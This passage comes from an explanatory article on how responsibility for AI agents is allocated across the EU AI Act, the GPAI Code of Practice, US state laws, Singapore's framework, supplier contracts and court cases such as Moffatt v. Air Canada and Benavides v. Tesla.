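Large AI developers need more than one such person. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets a code for providers of general-purpose models. Providers that follow the code have to allocate four responsibilities for the most serious risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They also have to give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. In the customer-service company, a board member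 might be responsible for oversight, the customer-service manager for ownership, the privacy officer for support and monitoring, and an internal auditor for assurance. The auditor should not report to the manager, because she would be checking the manager's work.

Professionals have a further duty to exercise the independent judgment their role requires. An article on Mondaq argues that a lawyer, doctor or financial adviser who consistently defers to an agent at some point abdicates that duty. After an error, she will have to show that she used her own judgment, and the agent's good record won't be evidence that she did. The article recommends random manual checks and clear rules for stopping an agent, with enough support from the organisation that stopping is normal. So professionals can still have this duty when their workload is bad, but a firm that makes it impossible to fulfil should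 share the blame.

### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The EU's AI Act assigns most oversight duties to organisations, and only for "high-risk" systems.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | A system that can automatically record events over its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider, partly through measures for the deployer to carry out | A design that lets people understand, override and stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias |
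| 26 | Deployer | Following the instructions, assigning suitable overseers, monitoring the system, and keeping the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 72 | Provider | Collecting and analysing data on the system's performance after sale, according to a written plan |

Article 26 requires overseers to have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This covers much of what Green found missing, though it doesn't mention time, which a company would have to read into "support". These articles don't require deployers to measure how many errors their overseers catch. The duty to train staff has also weakened. Since July 2026, under an amendment in the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, providers and deployers have to support their staff's knowledge of AI but don't have to guarantee any particular level.

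The email agent is probably not high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists high-risk uses such as recruitment, exam scoring, credit scoring and safety components in transport, and answering a question about a bill isn't among them. The company would still have duties under the GDPR, and the rules on telling people they are dealing with an AI system have applied since 2 August 2026.

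The agent could become high-risk if the company let it score customers' creditworthiness to decide who gets a payment plan. Having an employee sign each decision would not avoid the stricter rules. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines treat human oversight as a way of complying, which doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk. Systems used for narrow or preparatory tasks can be exempt, but not if they profile people.

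The change could also make the company a provider. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. The original provider then has to supply technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk use. But according to Legal 500, a line in the terms of use may not keep a product out of the high-risk category if its marketing promotes a high-risk use.

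Companies can't easily avoid being deployers by leaving the technical work to others. The law firm Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) explains that, under the Commission's guidelines on transparency, a deployer is whoever takes responsibility for the decision to use a system and for how it is used, even without technical control. A brand that only hires an advertising agency is not a deployer, but one that chooses the agency's AI tools probably is. By the same reasoning, the customer-service company remains the deployer when its agent runs in the platform operator's workspace.

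### Later deadlines and unfinished guidance

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. As National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* explains, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Articles 12, 14 and 26 are among the postponed provisions. Article 72 is in a different chapter, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems are also postponed.

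These dates are fixed, even if the standards that companies need are late. When the postponement was still a proposal, Laux said that an international standard on human oversight was not near completion. A system in use before its deadline falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This gives companies a reason to launch early, although a company that keeps giving its agent new tools may lose the exemption.

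| Guidance | Status |
|---|---|
| Which systems are high-risk | Draft published in May 2026, not final by 20 November |
| How to comply with the high-risk duties | Still to come when the classification draft appeared |
| Transparency | Published on 20 July 2026, and in the Official Journal on 12 November |
| Monitoring plan under Article 72, with a template | Due by 2 September 2027 |

Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) note in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the May draft deals only with classification. A company can use the draft to work out whether it will need overseers, but not how many it will need or how to test them. The template for monitoring plans may arrive only three months before the first deadline.

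Mondaq's *Commission Assesses Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-generated Content* describes a rule that requires deployers to disclose when AI generated a text meant to inform the public on a matter of public interest. Deployers are exempt if the text has had human review or editorial control and someone holds responsibility for it. The exemption makes sense if the editor has checked the text, but it also gives publishers a reason to add a name without a check, which is the kind of incentive Green warns about.

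### Illinois, California and Singapore

Other governments assign the main responsibility differently. Illinois has turned to annual audits of the companies that develop the most capable models, as the law firm Morrison Foerster described in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Such an audit might find that a model often confuses people with similar names, but it would not find that a customer-service company had chosen a prompt that hides most of the email.

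California has regulated employers through a ban on firing decisions made by AI alone, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*. The ban matches the most common approach in Green's survey and has the same weakness. If a manager confirms a list of dismissals in five minutes, a human has taken part, but the employees have gained very little. How much the ban protects employees will depend on how much independent review regulators and courts require.

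The framework for AI agents from Singapore's regulator, IMDA, divides responsibility among developers, deployers and users. In the email case, the provider would be responsible for disclosing faults, the company for choosing access limits and the employee for how they use the agent. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) adds cloud platforms and open-source projects, and concludes that no single actor can ensure that agents are reliable and secure. IMDA's framework fits shared work better than a law aimed at one party, but it is voluntary, so the customer couldn't use it to claim compensation.

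### What courts have decided

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the case closest to the email. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, but according to another page on the same website, the airline gave no refunds after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions.

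The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia rejected that argument. It held that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had no reason to know that one page was more reliable than another. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

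This was a small claim, and the decision doesn't bind other courts. The tribunal didn't have to decide whether the chatbot's supplier or any employee should share the cost, because the dispute was only between the customer and the airline. But the decision does support the settled point in the email case, that a company is responsible to its customers for what its software tells them.

Suppliers may also be liable to people who are not their customers. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant claims that Workday's screening software discriminated against him when he applied to other companies. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 she let other applicants join the age discrimination claim. Neither ruling found that the software discriminated, but Workday could not end the case merely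 by pointing out that the employers made the hiring decisions.

A jury in Florida has put percentages on shared responsibility. In *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025), a driver using Tesla's Autopilot looked for his dropped phone and hit a parked vehicle, killing a woman and injuring her companion. The jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla. Of $129 million in compensatory damages, Tesla's share was

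$$0.33 \times \$129\text{ million} \approx \$42.6\text{ million},$$

and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. The verdict concerned one car and one crash, but it shows that a jury can blame an inattentive supervisor and still hold the manufacturer liable for a system that relied on his attention.

Lawyers have produced many of the clearest cases of unchecked AI work, because opponents and judges look up their citations. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a lawyer in California used AI tools to write an outline and sent it to colleagues at another firm, who put its contents into a brief. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong in some way, and at least two cited authorities did not exist. The special master, a lawyer appointed by the court to handle part of the case, ordered the two firms to pay $31,100 and declined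 to penalise individual lawyers.

The decision to penalise the firms suits shared work because it gives them a reason to agree on who checks what. The colleagues didn't know that AI had written the outline, and the person who prepared it could assume that they would check the brief, so each firm missed a check that the other might have made.

Courts sometimes hold individual professionals accountable for the work they submit. In *Ayinde v. Haringey* (2025), the High Court in London dealt with two cases in which lawyers had submitted false citations, and referred lawyers from both to their professional regulators. It also called on people in leadership roles, such as managing partners, to take practical measures to prevent misuse of AI.

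In October 2025 Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee for an A$440,000 report to the Australian government. The report cited works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version that it had used a language model. No court ruled on the matter, so the refund sets no legal standard for how carefully consultants must check AI-assisted work.

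### Contracts between providers and deployers

A company that has paid its customer may try to recover the money from a supplier, and how much it recovers depends largely on their contract. Suppose the disclosure costs the company €200,000, and the supplier caused it by hiding a fault. If the contract limits the supplier's liability to a year's fees of €30,000, and no law overrides the limit, the company bears the other €170,000. The supplier then has little financial reason to prevent the next such loss, even though it is in the best position to do so.

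Contracts also determine whether anyone can find out what happened. For high-risk systems, the revised Article 25 will require a written agreement between the provider and its suppliers of models, tools and components. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help the provider needs to meet its obligations. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose model. Legal 500 reports that breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

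The requirement doesn't cover ordinary uses such as the email agent, so the customer-service company has to negotiate similar terms itself. It could ask the provider to report known faults within a few days and to announce model updates before they take effect. It needs the platform operator to share the logs, including the field that records who was responsible for each step, and to promise to keep them long enough for a customer to complain. A small company may lack the bargaining power to get these terms, but it can still choose a supplier that offers them, or keep the agent away from records whose disclosure would seriously harm the company.
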